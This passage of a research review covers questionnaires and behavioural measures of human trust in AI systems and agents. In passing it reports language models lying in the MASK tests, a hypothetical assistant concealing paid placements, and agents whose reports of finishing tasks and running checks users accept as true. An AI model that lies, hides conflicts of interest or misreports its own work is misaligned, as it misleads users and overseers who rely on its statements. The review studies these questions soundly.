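
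### The same two factors in ratings of AI

Other researchers have found a similar division in ratings of AI. Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, started from the theory that trust rests on ability, benevolence and integrity. They wrote 11 items about "smart technologies" and gave them to 640 American adults in April 2021. The benevolence and integrity items formed one factor, which they named human-like trust, and the competence items formed the other, which they named functionality trust.

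Honesty and dependability loaded on different factors. The two items about being honest and truthful loaded on human-like trust at 0.82 and 0.79, while "reliable" and "dependable" loaded on functionality trust at 0.92 and 0.84. All four loaded close to zero on the other factor. This supports the theories that count dependability as part of performance and goes against Mayer and colleagues' scheme, which counts consistent conduct as part of integrity.

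The item "Smart technologies keep their commitments and deliver on their promises" was harder to place. It loaded at 0.60 on human-like trust and 0.29 on functionality trust. This makes sense, because a broken promise can be a sign of bad faith or of poor performance. If an agent says "I'll book it" and then doesn't, the user may not know which to blame.

The two scores correlated at 0.75, so they shared about 56% of their variation. Their links to people's intention to use the technology were also similar, though slightly stronger for functionality trust. A company that only wanted to predict who would use its product would therefore gain little from measuring both.

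Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested the scale on a chatbot. They asked 403 American adults to read a description of a new AI model and rate it before talking to it. They compared the two-factor model of the ratings that Choung and colleagues had found with a three-factor model that separated benevolence from integrity. Both fitted the data almost equally well, but Liu and colleagues discarded the three-factor model because benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, which made them practically the same measurement.

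The experiment also provided the kind of test that Malle and Ullman had called for. Half of the participants read that the chatbot came from an American company, and half that it came from a Chinese one. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect, but left functionality trust unchanged, which a single overall impression would not easily explain. The participants evidently thought that a machine could work well without having good intentions or being truthful. However, they had not yet used the chatbot, and both labels referred to the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so their ratings reflected its supposed origin and not its behaviour.

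Benevolence and integrity ratings were almost perfectly correlated, which makes it hard to measure honesty separately from kindness. People separated honesty from dependability much better. If an agent apologises warmly for every failed booking, its human-like trust score might rise because users find it considerate, even if they don't believe it any more. Researchers could use the honesty items alone, but a score based on one or two items contains more random error. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that benevolence and integrity formed one factor and competence another, in large surveys in China and the United States.

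The line between the factors also depends on which items researchers include. Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, had 151 people rate human and AI agents in imagined scenarios, using pairs of opposites. They looked for two factors, cognitive trust, which comes from reasoning about an agent's qualities, and affective trust, which is emotional. They found both, with a correlation of 0.78, but dropped the pair "insincere–sincere" because it didn't meet their criteria for belonging clearly to one factor. Users may judge an agent's sincerity partly from evidence and partly from feeling.

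Reliability may also mean something different when people judge each other rather than machines. *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (Abele, Hauke and colleagues, 2016), a study of how people describe themselves, associates "fair and reliable" behaviour with morality and treats competence as a separate quality. This fits everyday usage, where calling a friend unreliable means they have let someone down, but calling a printer unreliable means it has a fault. AI agents can both make promises and have faults. Questionnaires for machines count reliability as performance, but some users may feel let down when an agent misses a booking.

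### When "honest" does not seem to apply

All of these scores depend on the assumption that people have an opinion about a machine's honesty. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* by adding the options "Non-applicable to robots in general" and "Non-applicable to this robot" to several trust questionnaires. In their first study, 78 people read about a robot that takes a wrong turn while guiding them to a meeting room. A fire alarm then goes off, and the robot beckons them in the opposite direction to the exit sign.

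Participants who answered the sincerity and ethics items of an early version of the MDMT said on average that 34% of those items did not apply to robots in general. For the capability and reliability items, the figure was 7%. "Truthful" was among the most disputed words, and about 43% of those who saw it thought it could not describe any robot. Only 21 people answered each set of items, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the sets is large.

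Participants' explanations of their answers show that they interpreted the same question differently. Some gave high ratings for honesty because they thought robots cannot lie or have bad intentions. As one put it, "Even if they say something that is dishonest, it is honest to them." Others gave low ratings because they thought robots have no feelings. Some answered about the programmer instead of the robot. Those who felt they had too little information tended to choose the middle of the scale.

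A second study, with 126 people, added a story about a talking humanoid robot. Before a computer game, the robot promises not to use a power that freezes the other player, but it then freezes the participant, apologises and says it pushed the wrong button. People who could choose the "non-applicable" options marked an average of 19% of the sincerity and ethics items as inapplicable to robots in general after the fire story, but only 4% after the game story. Which robot they had just read about should not have affected their answers about robots in general. People seem to decide whether a machine can be honest partly by whether it behaves like something capable of honesty.

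Chita-Tegmark and colleagues also compared people who had these options with people who had to rate every item, and found that the average scores barely differed. On the sincerity and ethics items, for example, both groups gave the robot in the fire story an average of 4.03 out of 7. Forcing people to answer therefore didn't noticeably bias the averages, which is reassuring for studies that compare only those.

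Individual answers are harder to interpret. People were more likely to choose "Neither disagree nor agree" for the items that others often called inapplicable. A 4 for "The robot is truthful" might therefore mean that the robot seems moderately truthful, that the respondent can't tell, or that the question makes no sense to them. A 7 might come from someone who has checked a machine's statements and found them accurate, or from someone who believes that machines can't lie. The second person would keep giving a 7 however often the machine misled people, unless they gave up that belief.

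Nobody seems to have repeated this study with language models. The robot in the game is probably the better guide to them, because it makes promises and apologises in words, as AI agents do. If so, few users would consider honesty inapplicable to an agent, but some might still assume that software can't lie. Language models lied in the MASK tests, which suggests that this assumption is wrong. Researchers could identify users who hold it by asking "Could this system lie to you?" before asking whether the system is honest.

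## Questionnaires for trust in AI and the studies that test them

The most common questionnaire for trust in AI comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury's 2000 paper, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Some items are about honesty and others about dependability, but researchers often combine all the answers into one score. Two studies published in 2025 both found that answers depend strongly on how a system behaves, but they disagree about whether one score is enough.

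### The Trust in Automation Scale

Jian and colleagues used cluster analysis, a statistical method for sorting things into groups, to find out which words belong with trust in machines. They found one cluster for trust and another for distrust, and drew 12 items from them. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, list the items, which respondents rate from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Extremely"):

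| Trust items | Distrust items |
|---|---|
| I am confident in the system | The system is deceptive |
| The system provides security | The system behaves in an underhanded manner |
| The system has integrity | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output |
| The system is dependable | I am wary of the system |
| The system is reliable | The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome |
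| I can trust the system | |
| I am familiar with the system | |

The traveller who rated a booking agent at the start of this report answered four of these items. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, so researchers who follow them reverse the scores on the five distrust items and average all 12.

Three items are clearly about honesty ("integrity", "deceptive" and "underhanded") and two are about dependability ("dependable" and "reliable"). The item about suspicion could measure either. One traveller might suspect that an agent's prices are out of date, and another might suspect that it steers customers towards hotels that pay commission. Both would agree that they are suspicious of its "intent, action, or output".

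The item about familiarity fits the scale poorly. In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, it correlated with the rest of the scale at only 0.33 to 0.39, while most other items correlated at well over 0.6. This makes sense, because someone who has used a bad agent for a year is familiar with it but may not trust it.

### How scores respond to failure and deception

McGrath and colleagues ran four studies with American participants recruited online. In the first, 270 people each read a short story about a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or a virtual assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. The system performed well in half of the stories and badly in the other half. In the bad version of the phone story, the user picks the assistant's top recommendation, finds that the reception is poor and the data allowance too small, and can't leave the contract for six months.

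The second study, with another 270 people, varied the system's integrity instead and replaced the medical app with one for booking flights. In the low-integrity version of the phone story, the assistant puts companies that paid for a higher position at the top of its list. It doesn't tell the user, who chooses the first plan and pays more than necessary.

Average scores on the 12-item scale differed by 1.6 to 2.0 points between the good and bad performers, and by about 1.7 to 2.3 points between the systems with high and low integrity. These are very large effects for a seven-point scale. The third and fourth studies used only the phone story, with 182 and 180 participants. Half of the participants answered the full scale, and the other half answered a new three-item version. The table gives the average scores for the phone assistant in all four studies.

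| What the story varied | Questionnaire | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (study 1) | 12 items | 3.38 | 5.03 |
| Integrity (study 2) | 12 items | 2.83 | 5.09 |
| Performance (study 3) | 12 items | 3.45 | 5.05 |
| Performance (study 3) | 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 |
| Integrity (study 4) | 12 items | 3.19 | 4.79 |
| Integrity (study 4) | 3 items | 2.92 | 5.30 |

An assistant that gave poor advice and one that hid its sponsors received similar scores. A company that saw only a score of about 3 would know something was wrong, but not whether to improve the recommendations or disclose the sponsors.

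McGrath and colleagues wrote the short version because 12 questions take too long to ask repeatedly during a task, which researchers need to do to track changes in trust. They looked for items that correlated strongly with the rest of the scale and with people's stated intention to use the system. The three they chose were "I can trust the AI assistant", "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "The AI assistant is reliable".

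None of these items mentions honesty, yet their average rating was 2.4 points lower when the assistant hid its sponsors. Cronbach's alpha for the three items was 0.97, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.92, so ratings of "reliable" must have fallen with the other two. People apparently judge a system's reliability by whether it has misled them as well as by how well it performs.

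In the stories, however, the assistant that hid its sponsors also gave worse advice. Its user paid too much, while the honest assistant put the best plan at the top. Participants may therefore have rated the first assistant lower because of the bad plan, not the concealment. A cleaner test would include an assistant that hides its sponsors but still recommends the best plan for the user.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the short version has no integrity item because performance matters most to people when they decide whether to trust AI. The way they selected items could also explain the omission. The answer to a general question such as "I can trust the AI assistant" reflects a respondent's whole opinion of the system, so it will almost always correlate better with the total than the answer to a question about one quality. "Reliable" may have correlated well for the same reason, if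 people use it as a general compliment.

People who said they generally trust machines tended to give higher scores, especially when the system in the story had behaved well. How much people generally trust others made little difference in most comparisons. This fits the view that people don't simply extend their trust in humans to machines, although the systems in the stories barely behaved like people.

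Trust scores also strongly predicted people's intentions. In the fourth study, adding the short version to a statistical model raised the share of variation in intentions that it explained from 51% to 88%. But one of the intention questions was whether people would follow the system's recommendation, and participants answered it just after rating their trust in the same imaginary assistant. With a match this close, the two sets of questions may have measured much the same opinion. The result is therefore weak evidence that people who trust a real system will use it.

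### One score or two

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the same scale under another name, Trust between People and Automation. Its 1,485 American participants each watched a video of an automated car and a video of a chatbot, and answered all 12 items after each video. Each participant saw one of the two systems behave well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one said, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a pedestrian at a crossing, apparently without slowing down.

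Scharowski and colleagues then compared a model with one factor to a model with separate factors for trust and distrust. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a grouping chosen in advance reproduces the correlations between answers. On the comparative fit index, a common measure of fit with a maximum of 1, researchers usually look for at least 0.95. The one-factor model scored 0.887 and the two-factor model 0.952. On another measure, for which lower is better and the usual limit is 0.06, the models scored 0.157 and 0.103. The two-factor model therefore fit the answers better, but it still missed the usual limit on the second measure.

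Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, so they shared about half of their variation. Jian and colleagues had found correlations of about −0.95, which would make distrust little more than the opposite of trust. Scharowski and colleagues therefore "strongly advise against" a single score. They recommend averaging the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately, without reversing any answers.

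Suppose someone answers 5 to every item. Each trust item counts as 5, and each distrust item counts as 8 − 5 = 3 after reversal. The single score is

$$\frac{(7 \times 5) + (5 \times 3)}{12} \approx 4.17$$

Someone who answers 4 to everything, the midpoint of the scale, gets 4.00. The single score hardly distinguishes them, and it does little better with more extreme answers:

| Answer to every item | Single score | Trust score | Distrust score |
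|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.17 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 4.50 | 7 | 7 |

People could have good reasons for such answers. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who has seen a chatbot write good poems but fail to provide accurate scientific references, and so has grounds for both trust and distrust. Someone who has never used a chatbot has grounds for neither, and might answer 1 or 2 to every question. A single score puts both near the middle, together with people who have used the chatbot often and find it mediocre.

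Someone who answers 5 to every question may have stopped reading them. If trust and distrust items are combined into a single score, reversing the distrust items keeps these careless respondents near the middle of the scale. With separate scores, they seem to feel strong trust and strong distrust at once, so researchers who use two scores need another way to find careless answers. Scharowski and colleagues included items that told participants which answer to choose, and removed people who chose a different one.

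McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, and in their first study "I am wary of the system" loaded on both. They still averaged all 12 items, arguing that the scale's high internal consistency (an alpha of 0.94 in that study) suggests the items measure a similar thing. This is the main conflict between the two papers, and Scharowski and colleagues have the better argument, because a high alpha doesn't show that a questionnaire measures only one thing.

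For some purposes, it hardly matters whether trust and distrust are scored separately. When Scharowski and colleagues replaced the good chatbot with the bad one, average trust fell from 4.57 to 2.00 and average distrust rose from 2.31 to 4.81, a difference that a single score would also have detected. Two scores are more useful when users have mixed experiences, or when a company changes something that might affect only trust or only distrust. For example, if a travel agent starts to offer free cancellation, customers might become less wary of it without thinking that it books trips any better.

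It is still unclear whether trust and distrust are different attitudes. The distrust items are all worded negatively and the trust items are all worded positively, and people sometimes respond to the wording as well as the content. Both papers acknowledge that this could have produced the second factor. Scharowski and colleagues argue that theory also supports the distinction. For example, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann associated distrust with stronger and more negative emotions than trust, and McKnight and Chervany's work on online customers also treats the two as separate.

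Scharowski and colleagues also asked participants about their emotions. Trust scores correlated at 0.41 with positive emotions and −0.32 with negative ones, while distrust scores correlated at −0.17 and 0.46. If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, its correlation with positive emotions would be −0.41 instead of −0.17. But a habit of choosing high numbers could produce the same pattern, because people with this habit report more trust, more distrust and more of every emotion, which pushes all four correlations upwards. Researchers could test this by adding items such as "The system never deceives me" and "The system is not dependable", and checking whether answers group by meaning or by wording.

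Even if the two factors are real, they don't correspond to honesty and dependability. The trust factor includes "the system has integrity" as well as "dependable" and "reliable", while the distrust factor includes "deceptive" and "underhanded". A traveller who thinks an agent lies about prices should therefore give it a lower trust score and a higher distrust score, but so should a traveller whose bookings keep failing. To find out what users think about an agent's honesty, researchers have to look at the answers to individual items.

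### A questionnaire for one piece of health advice

Some items in general questionnaires also make little sense for particular uses of AI. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) doubt that patients can meaningfully say whether a health-advice system "behaves in an underhanded manner". They also argue that most questionnaires that claim to measure trust measure perceived trustworthiness instead. Their own scale, TAIGHA, measures how people feel about following one specific piece of advice and what they expect to happen if they do.

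Kopka and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1, to write 60 candidate items. Software removed items that were too similar to others or didn't group consistently, which left 28. Ten experts then rated how relevant each item was, and the researchers kept the ten with the best ratings. Thirty members of the public checked that the items were clear.

In the main test, 385 people in the United Kingdom each read a description of a patient's symptoms and decided whether the patient should seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait for the problem to pass. They then read advice from an AI system, decided again and answered the ten items on a five-point scale. The five trust items include "I feel a sense of trust toward the AI's advice" and "I believe the AI's advice will help me make good health decisions". The five distrust items include "I think following the AI's advice could pose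 health risks".

Two factors again fitted the answers better than one, but they correlated at −0.84, and the wording of some items makes the distinction hard to interpret. One trust item is "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and one distrust item is "I feel uncomfortable with the idea of following the AI's advice." These items are nearly opposites, and it is hard to see how someone could sincerely agree with both. Their wording is probably at least part of the reason they fall into different factors.

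TAIGHA has no item about honesty, and it can't measure perceived dependability because it concerns only a single piece of advice. One benefit of this narrow focus is that scores on its trust items correlated somewhat more strongly with whether people changed their decision to match the advice (0.35) than scores on the Trust in Automation Scale did (0.24), although only 146 participants could be included in that comparison.

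Average answers to the trust items ranged from 3.55 to 3.78 out of 5. This leaves limited room for scores to rise, so a hospital that improved an already popular system might see little change in them. The four-item short version keeps two trust items and two distrust items. Kopka and colleagues offer it to researchers who would otherwise write a single question of their own.

### A questionnaire for language models

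In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues wanted to measure users' opinions of a language model's qualities rather than their willingness to rely on it. They started from the eight aspects of trustworthiness in TrustLLM, a framework for testing language models. They thought users couldn't judge one of these, machine ethics, reliably, so they replaced it with compliance with the law. They wrote one item for each aspect.

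Each item begins "I trust my primary LLM will", where "LLM" stands for large language model and "primary" means the one that the person uses most. Respondents answer from 0 to 10. The item for truthfulness is whether the model will "provide information that is factually accurate and reliable". The others ask whether it will:

- handle personal data securely
- give fair and unbiased responses
- avoid harmful content
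- perform well across topics and situations
- explain how it produces its responses
- use feedback to correct errors and biases
- comply with laws and regulations.

The truthfulness item is about accuracy, not honesty. Yankouskaya and colleagues describe truthfulness as "integrity, honesty, or accuracy" in their review of earlier research, as if these were one quality. But a model can be accurate without being honest, as the MASK tests showed. The item also combines accuracy with reliability. If a model is right about most things but gives a different answer each time it is asked about visas, a user may not know how to rate it on this item. No item covers whether the model would try to mislead the user.

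Yankouskaya and colleagues tested the scale on 752 people in the United Kingdom who used their main model almost daily or relied on it significantly. This requirement ensured that participants knew the system they were rating, but it excluded people who had stopped using a model because they no longer trusted it. The results therefore probably overstate how trustworthy people in general think these models are.

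All eight items loaded on one factor, and alpha was 0.90. The scale has only one item for each quality, and researchers usually need several to identify a quality as a separate factor using factor analysis. The single factor therefore mainly reflects what the eight qualities have in common, and it doesn't show that users see accuracy, privacy and safety as the same thing.

Some of that common element may be a general impression of the model. Users can check some of a model's answers but can rarely see what happens to their data, yet the accuracy item and the item about personal data correlated at 0.66. A general impression doesn't determine every answer, since the average was 7.9 for performance across topics but 5.9 for data security. That difference would disappear in a total score, and Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend looking at individual items to learn about particular qualities.

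Every item on the scale is worded in terms of trust, despite the scale's purpose. Someone who answers 8 to "I trust my primary LLM will handle my personal data securely" might believe that the company has good safeguards or have decided to take the risk. Wording such as "My primary LLM handles my personal data securely" would measure only the belief.

### Borrowing a questionnaire for human experts

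People often consult AI on questions they can't answer themselves, much as they consult doctors or lawyers. The Muenster inventory, which Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme published in 2015, measures trust in experts on such questions. It divides epistemic trustworthiness, meaning how far someone deserves to be believed as a source of knowledge, into expertise, integrity and benevolence. Mayer and colleagues proposed a similar division for organisations, with ability instead of expertise.

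The inventory separates what an adviser knows from whether the adviser is sincere, so it suits questions such as whether a stopover requires a visa. A traveller could think that an agent knows the rules but would play down a problem to complete a sale. The inventory has no separate dimension for dependability, so an agent that knows the rules but applies them on only half of the trips it handles would be hard to rate.

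Researchers studying AI don't always use the inventory to rate the AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to plan a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some versions had help from an AI assistant. Participants used the inventory to rate the adviser, and answered different questions about their trust in the assistant and in the two as a team.

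Participants rated the adviser lower on the inventory when the adviser failed to notice an invalid course, even though they all received a correct schedule in the end. Their trust in the assistant did not rise when it caught the mistake. Because participants didn't rate the assistant on the inventory, the study can't show whether they thought it was knowledgeable, sincere or well-meaning. A study of AI can therefore report that it "measured integrity" without having measured the integrity of the AI.

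### What the questionnaires ask

The table compares these questionnaires with the MDMT and the scale by Choung and colleagues, which the previous section described.

| Questionnaire | Honesty | Dependability | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation Scale (12 items) | "Has integrity", "deceptive", "underhanded" | "Dependable", "reliable" | "I can trust the system"; one score, or separate trust and distrust scores |
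| Its short version (3 items) | No item | "Reliable" | "I can trust the AI assistant"; one score |
| TAIGHA (10 items) | No item | No item | "I feel a sense of trust toward the AI's advice"; separate trust and distrust scores |
| Perceived trustworthiness of language models (8 items) | No item; "truthfulness" means accuracy | "Accurate and reliable"; performs well across topics | One total score |
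| Muenster inventory | Integrity score | No separate score | Scores for expertise, integrity and benevolence |
| MDMT, version 2 (20 items) | "Sincere", "candid", "genuine", "transparent" | "Reliable", "dependable", "consistent", "predictable" | Scores for performance trust and moral trust |
| Choung and colleagues' scale (11 items) | Two items, on being honest and truthful | "Reliable", "dependable" | Scores for functionality trust and human-like trust |

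Of the questionnaires for rating machines, only the MDMT and the scale by Choung and colleagues score their honesty and dependability items separately. The others can still be useful. A hospital could reasonably choose TAIGHA to find out whether patients feel comfortable with a piece of advice. But a study that uses TAIGHA, the short version of the Trust in Automation Scale or the scale for language models can't show that users think an AI system is honest.

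None of the questionnaires for machines has an item on whether a system reports its own actions truthfully, which is one of the most important questions about an AI agent. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), one mistake users make is to treat an agent's report that it has finished a task as proof that it ran the required checks. Verí's review also found no validated test that covers all the skills people need to supervise such agents. Researchers could add an item on the accuracy of an agent's reports, such as "When the agent says it has finished a task, it has finished it", and one on its candour, such as "If the agent failed, it would tell me".

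### Common faults

Many researchers write their own questions instead of using an established scale. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2021 review that found 30 scales for trust in automation and many single-question measures. A single question can make sense if people have to answer it every few minutes. But results are hard to compare if one study uses the question "How much do you trust this agent?" and another uses "Would you use this agent again?", even if both answers are reported as "trust".

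Changing an established scale can cause similar problems. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI modify the questionnaire they use, often by replacing "the system" with "the AI". People may judge the same technology differently under a different name, so a modified scale needs to be tested again, but this rarely happens. Different names for the same scale also cause confusion. Yankouskaya and colleagues list the Trust in Automation Scale and the Trust between People and Automation scale as two related measures, although both names refer to the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues.

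Some questionnaires also mix trust with the intention to use a system. TAIGHA includes the item "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and Kopka and colleagues defined trust as a "willingness to follow health advice" when they instructed the language model to write items. Yankouskaya and colleagues describe a short scale, the Trust-In-LLMs Index, with two dimensions, closeness and reliance. Questions that combine trust and intention to use can't identify people who trust a system but don't use it, or who use one they don't trust. They also make it less surprising, and less informative, when "trust" predicts intention to use a system.

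The evidence comes mostly from English speakers. McGrath et al. and Scharowski et al. recruited participants in the United States, while Kopka et al. and Yankouskaya et al. recruited theirs in the United Kingdom. A translated questionnaire may not measure the same thing as the original. For example, "integrity" has both a moral and an engineering sense, and a translator may have to choose between them.

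Researchers check for such problems by testing measurement invariance, which means that people in different groups who hold the same opinion give the same answers. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that their scale worked similarly for men and women, but they didn't compare countries. Sun, Liu and colleagues found the same two factors in their Chinese and American surveys, which suggests that people in both countries group the questions similarly. But a score of 5 may still mean different things in each country. If people in one country tend to avoid the ends of a scale, for example, their average can differ from another country's even when their opinions are the same.

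## Stated trust compared with what people do: measures of reliance

People's stated trust in an AI agent may not match their behaviour, so researchers also measure reliance by recording what people do. For example, a traveller who rates an agent 6 out of 7 for trust may still check every booking it makes. In a typical experiment, participants answer questions with advice from an AI system, and the researchers, who know the right answers, record when participants follow the advice. People who report more trust in a system tend to rely on it more, but usually only slightly.

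### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure is the agreement rate:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\text{final decisions that match the AI's}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

A high agreement rate doesn't prove that the AI influenced anyone. If a traveller and an agent both think that a trip needs no visa, they will agree with or without advice. Many experiments therefore ask people to answer before they see the advice and then let them change their minds. The switch rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports alongside the agreement rate, counts only the questions on which the two first disagreed:

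$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{decisions changed to match the AI's}}{\text{decisions that first differed from the AI's}}$$

When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, describe a measure for this called weight of advice, which comes from research on how people use advice in general:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

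Suppose a traveller guesses that a taxi will cost €40, the agent says €60, and the traveller settles on €50. The traveller has moved €10 of the €20 towards the agent's figure, so the weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, because the formula would divide by zero.

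None of the three measures accounts for whether the advice was right, so a user can get the same score by following an excellent adviser or a terrible one.

### Telling good advice from bad

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions about travel rules and gets 70 right. Clara accepts 56 of the right answers (80%) and 24 of the wrong ones (80%). David accepts 68 of the right answers (97%) and 12 of the wrong ones (40%). Both agree with the AI 80% of the time, but Clara accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so she would have done just as well by rejecting every fifth answer without reading it.

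On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one. Clara therefore gets 62 right answers (the 56 she accepted and the 6 wrong ones she rejected), and David gets 86. Clara would have got 70 by accepting every answer.

To see what the advice changed, researchers need to know what Clara and David thought before they saw it. Suppose each of them answered 65 questions correctly alone, in the following pattern:

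| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right at first | 45 | 20 |
| User wrong at first | 25 | 10 |

Clara and David each disagreed with the AI on 45 questions. The AI was right on 25 of these, and they were right on the other 20. Clara switched to the AI's answer on 11 of the 25 and 14 of the 20, while David switched on 23 of the 25 and 2 of the 20. Each switched 25 times in total, so their switch rates are also the same, at 56%.

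Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that would distinguish them. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the formulas. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people rightly follow the AI, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they rightly keep their own answer:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one}}{\text{questions where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

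$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right answers kept against the AI's wrong advice}}{\text{questions where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), an ideal user scores 1 on both RAIR and RSR. Clara scores 0.44 on RAIR and 0.30 on RSR, while David scores 0.92 and 0.90. Clara had 65 right answers before she received advice and 62 afterwards, so the advice hurt her results overall. Researchers need both scores because someone who always switches gets a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who never switches gets a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

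Researchers disagree about which decisions to count. In a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis found that ten used a traditional definition of appropriate reliance, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows how the first two differ. If a user and an AI are both right from the start, the traditional definition counts this as appropriate reliance, but Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. Clara relied appropriately on 62% of all questions but on only 38% of those where she and the AI disagreed, so two papers using different definitions could judge her reliance very differently.

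Another approach comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. Accepting a right answer counts as a hit, and accepting a wrong one counts as a false alarm. If $H$ is the share of right answers that a user accepts and $F$ is the share of wrong ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The first measure, $d'$ (pronounced "d prime"), is sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The second, $c$, is bias, the general tendency to accept or reject advice. It is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for people who tend to reject it.

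For Clara, $H$ and $F$ are both 0.80, so her $d'$ is 0. For David, $z(0.97)$ is about 1.90 and $z(0.40)$ is about −0.25, so his $d'$ is about 2.2. Clara and David have almost the same bias.

| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Switch rate | 56% | 56% |
| RAIR | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| RSR | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 0 | 2.2 |
| Bias ($c$) | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Final answers right | 62 | 86 |

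A user who accepted all 70 right answers would have an infinite $d'$, because the bell curve has no end. Researchers usually avoid this with a small correction. For example, *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces a rate of 1 with $(n-0.5)/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials.

Bias matters because people can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose another AI is right on 50 of 100 questions. One user accepts 45 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and another accepts 25 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Both judge 70 of the 100 answers correctly and have a $d'$ of 1.3. But the first user accepts half of the AI's wrong answers ($c$ = −0.6), while the second rejects half of its right ones ($c$ = 0.6). In medicine, where a missed tumour may do far more harm than an unnecessary scan, or the reverse, these users would need different help.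 *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the design of an AI system can shift users' threshold for accepting its answers, and that the usual measures of accuracy and agreement don't reveal this shift.

In practice, people seem much closer to Clara than to David. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer only 34% of the time when the AI was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. These averages correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a $c$ of about 0.6, so people were poor at recognising good advice and reluctant to take any.

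People could often answer the questions without the AI's help. When one person disagreed with an AI that was right, a second person who had not seen its advice chose the right answer 71% of the time. Sticking to their own answers was also a poor strategy overall, because the AI systems were right in 77% of cases. In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so people would have done better by taking more of its advice.

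These experiments involve advice, but the same calculation would work for an agent's actions. For a traveller, leaving a correct booking unchecked could count as a hit, and leaving a wrong one unchecked as a false alarm. A traveller who checks 20 of every 100 bookings at random would then have a $d'$ of about 0, even if 20 was a sensible number to check. This measure is difficult to apply because someone has to find out which of the unchecked bookings were wrong.

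### How well stated trust predicts reliance

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation that measured both people's stated trust and their dependence, meaning how often they used a system or followed its advice. The average correlation across people was low, even though many researchers have treated reliance as a measure of trust. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), puts the correlation at 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. At that correlation, if both measures followed a bell curve, the more trusting of two randomly chosen people would also be the more dependent only about 55% of the time.

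The correlations in the earlier version ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from a study with six participants. In the largest study, which had 360 participants, trust correlated at 0.30 with following a less automated system and at 0.09 with following a more automated one. The average may be slightly too high, because one paper reported a value for its significant correlation but not for its non-significant one.

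Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. A company that improves its agent should therefore expect people's use of it to rise less than their trust ratings.

Stated trust and reliance may also differ when a system makes mistakes. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice and concluded that reliance doesn't consistently fall along with reported trust. However, only one of the six deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next.

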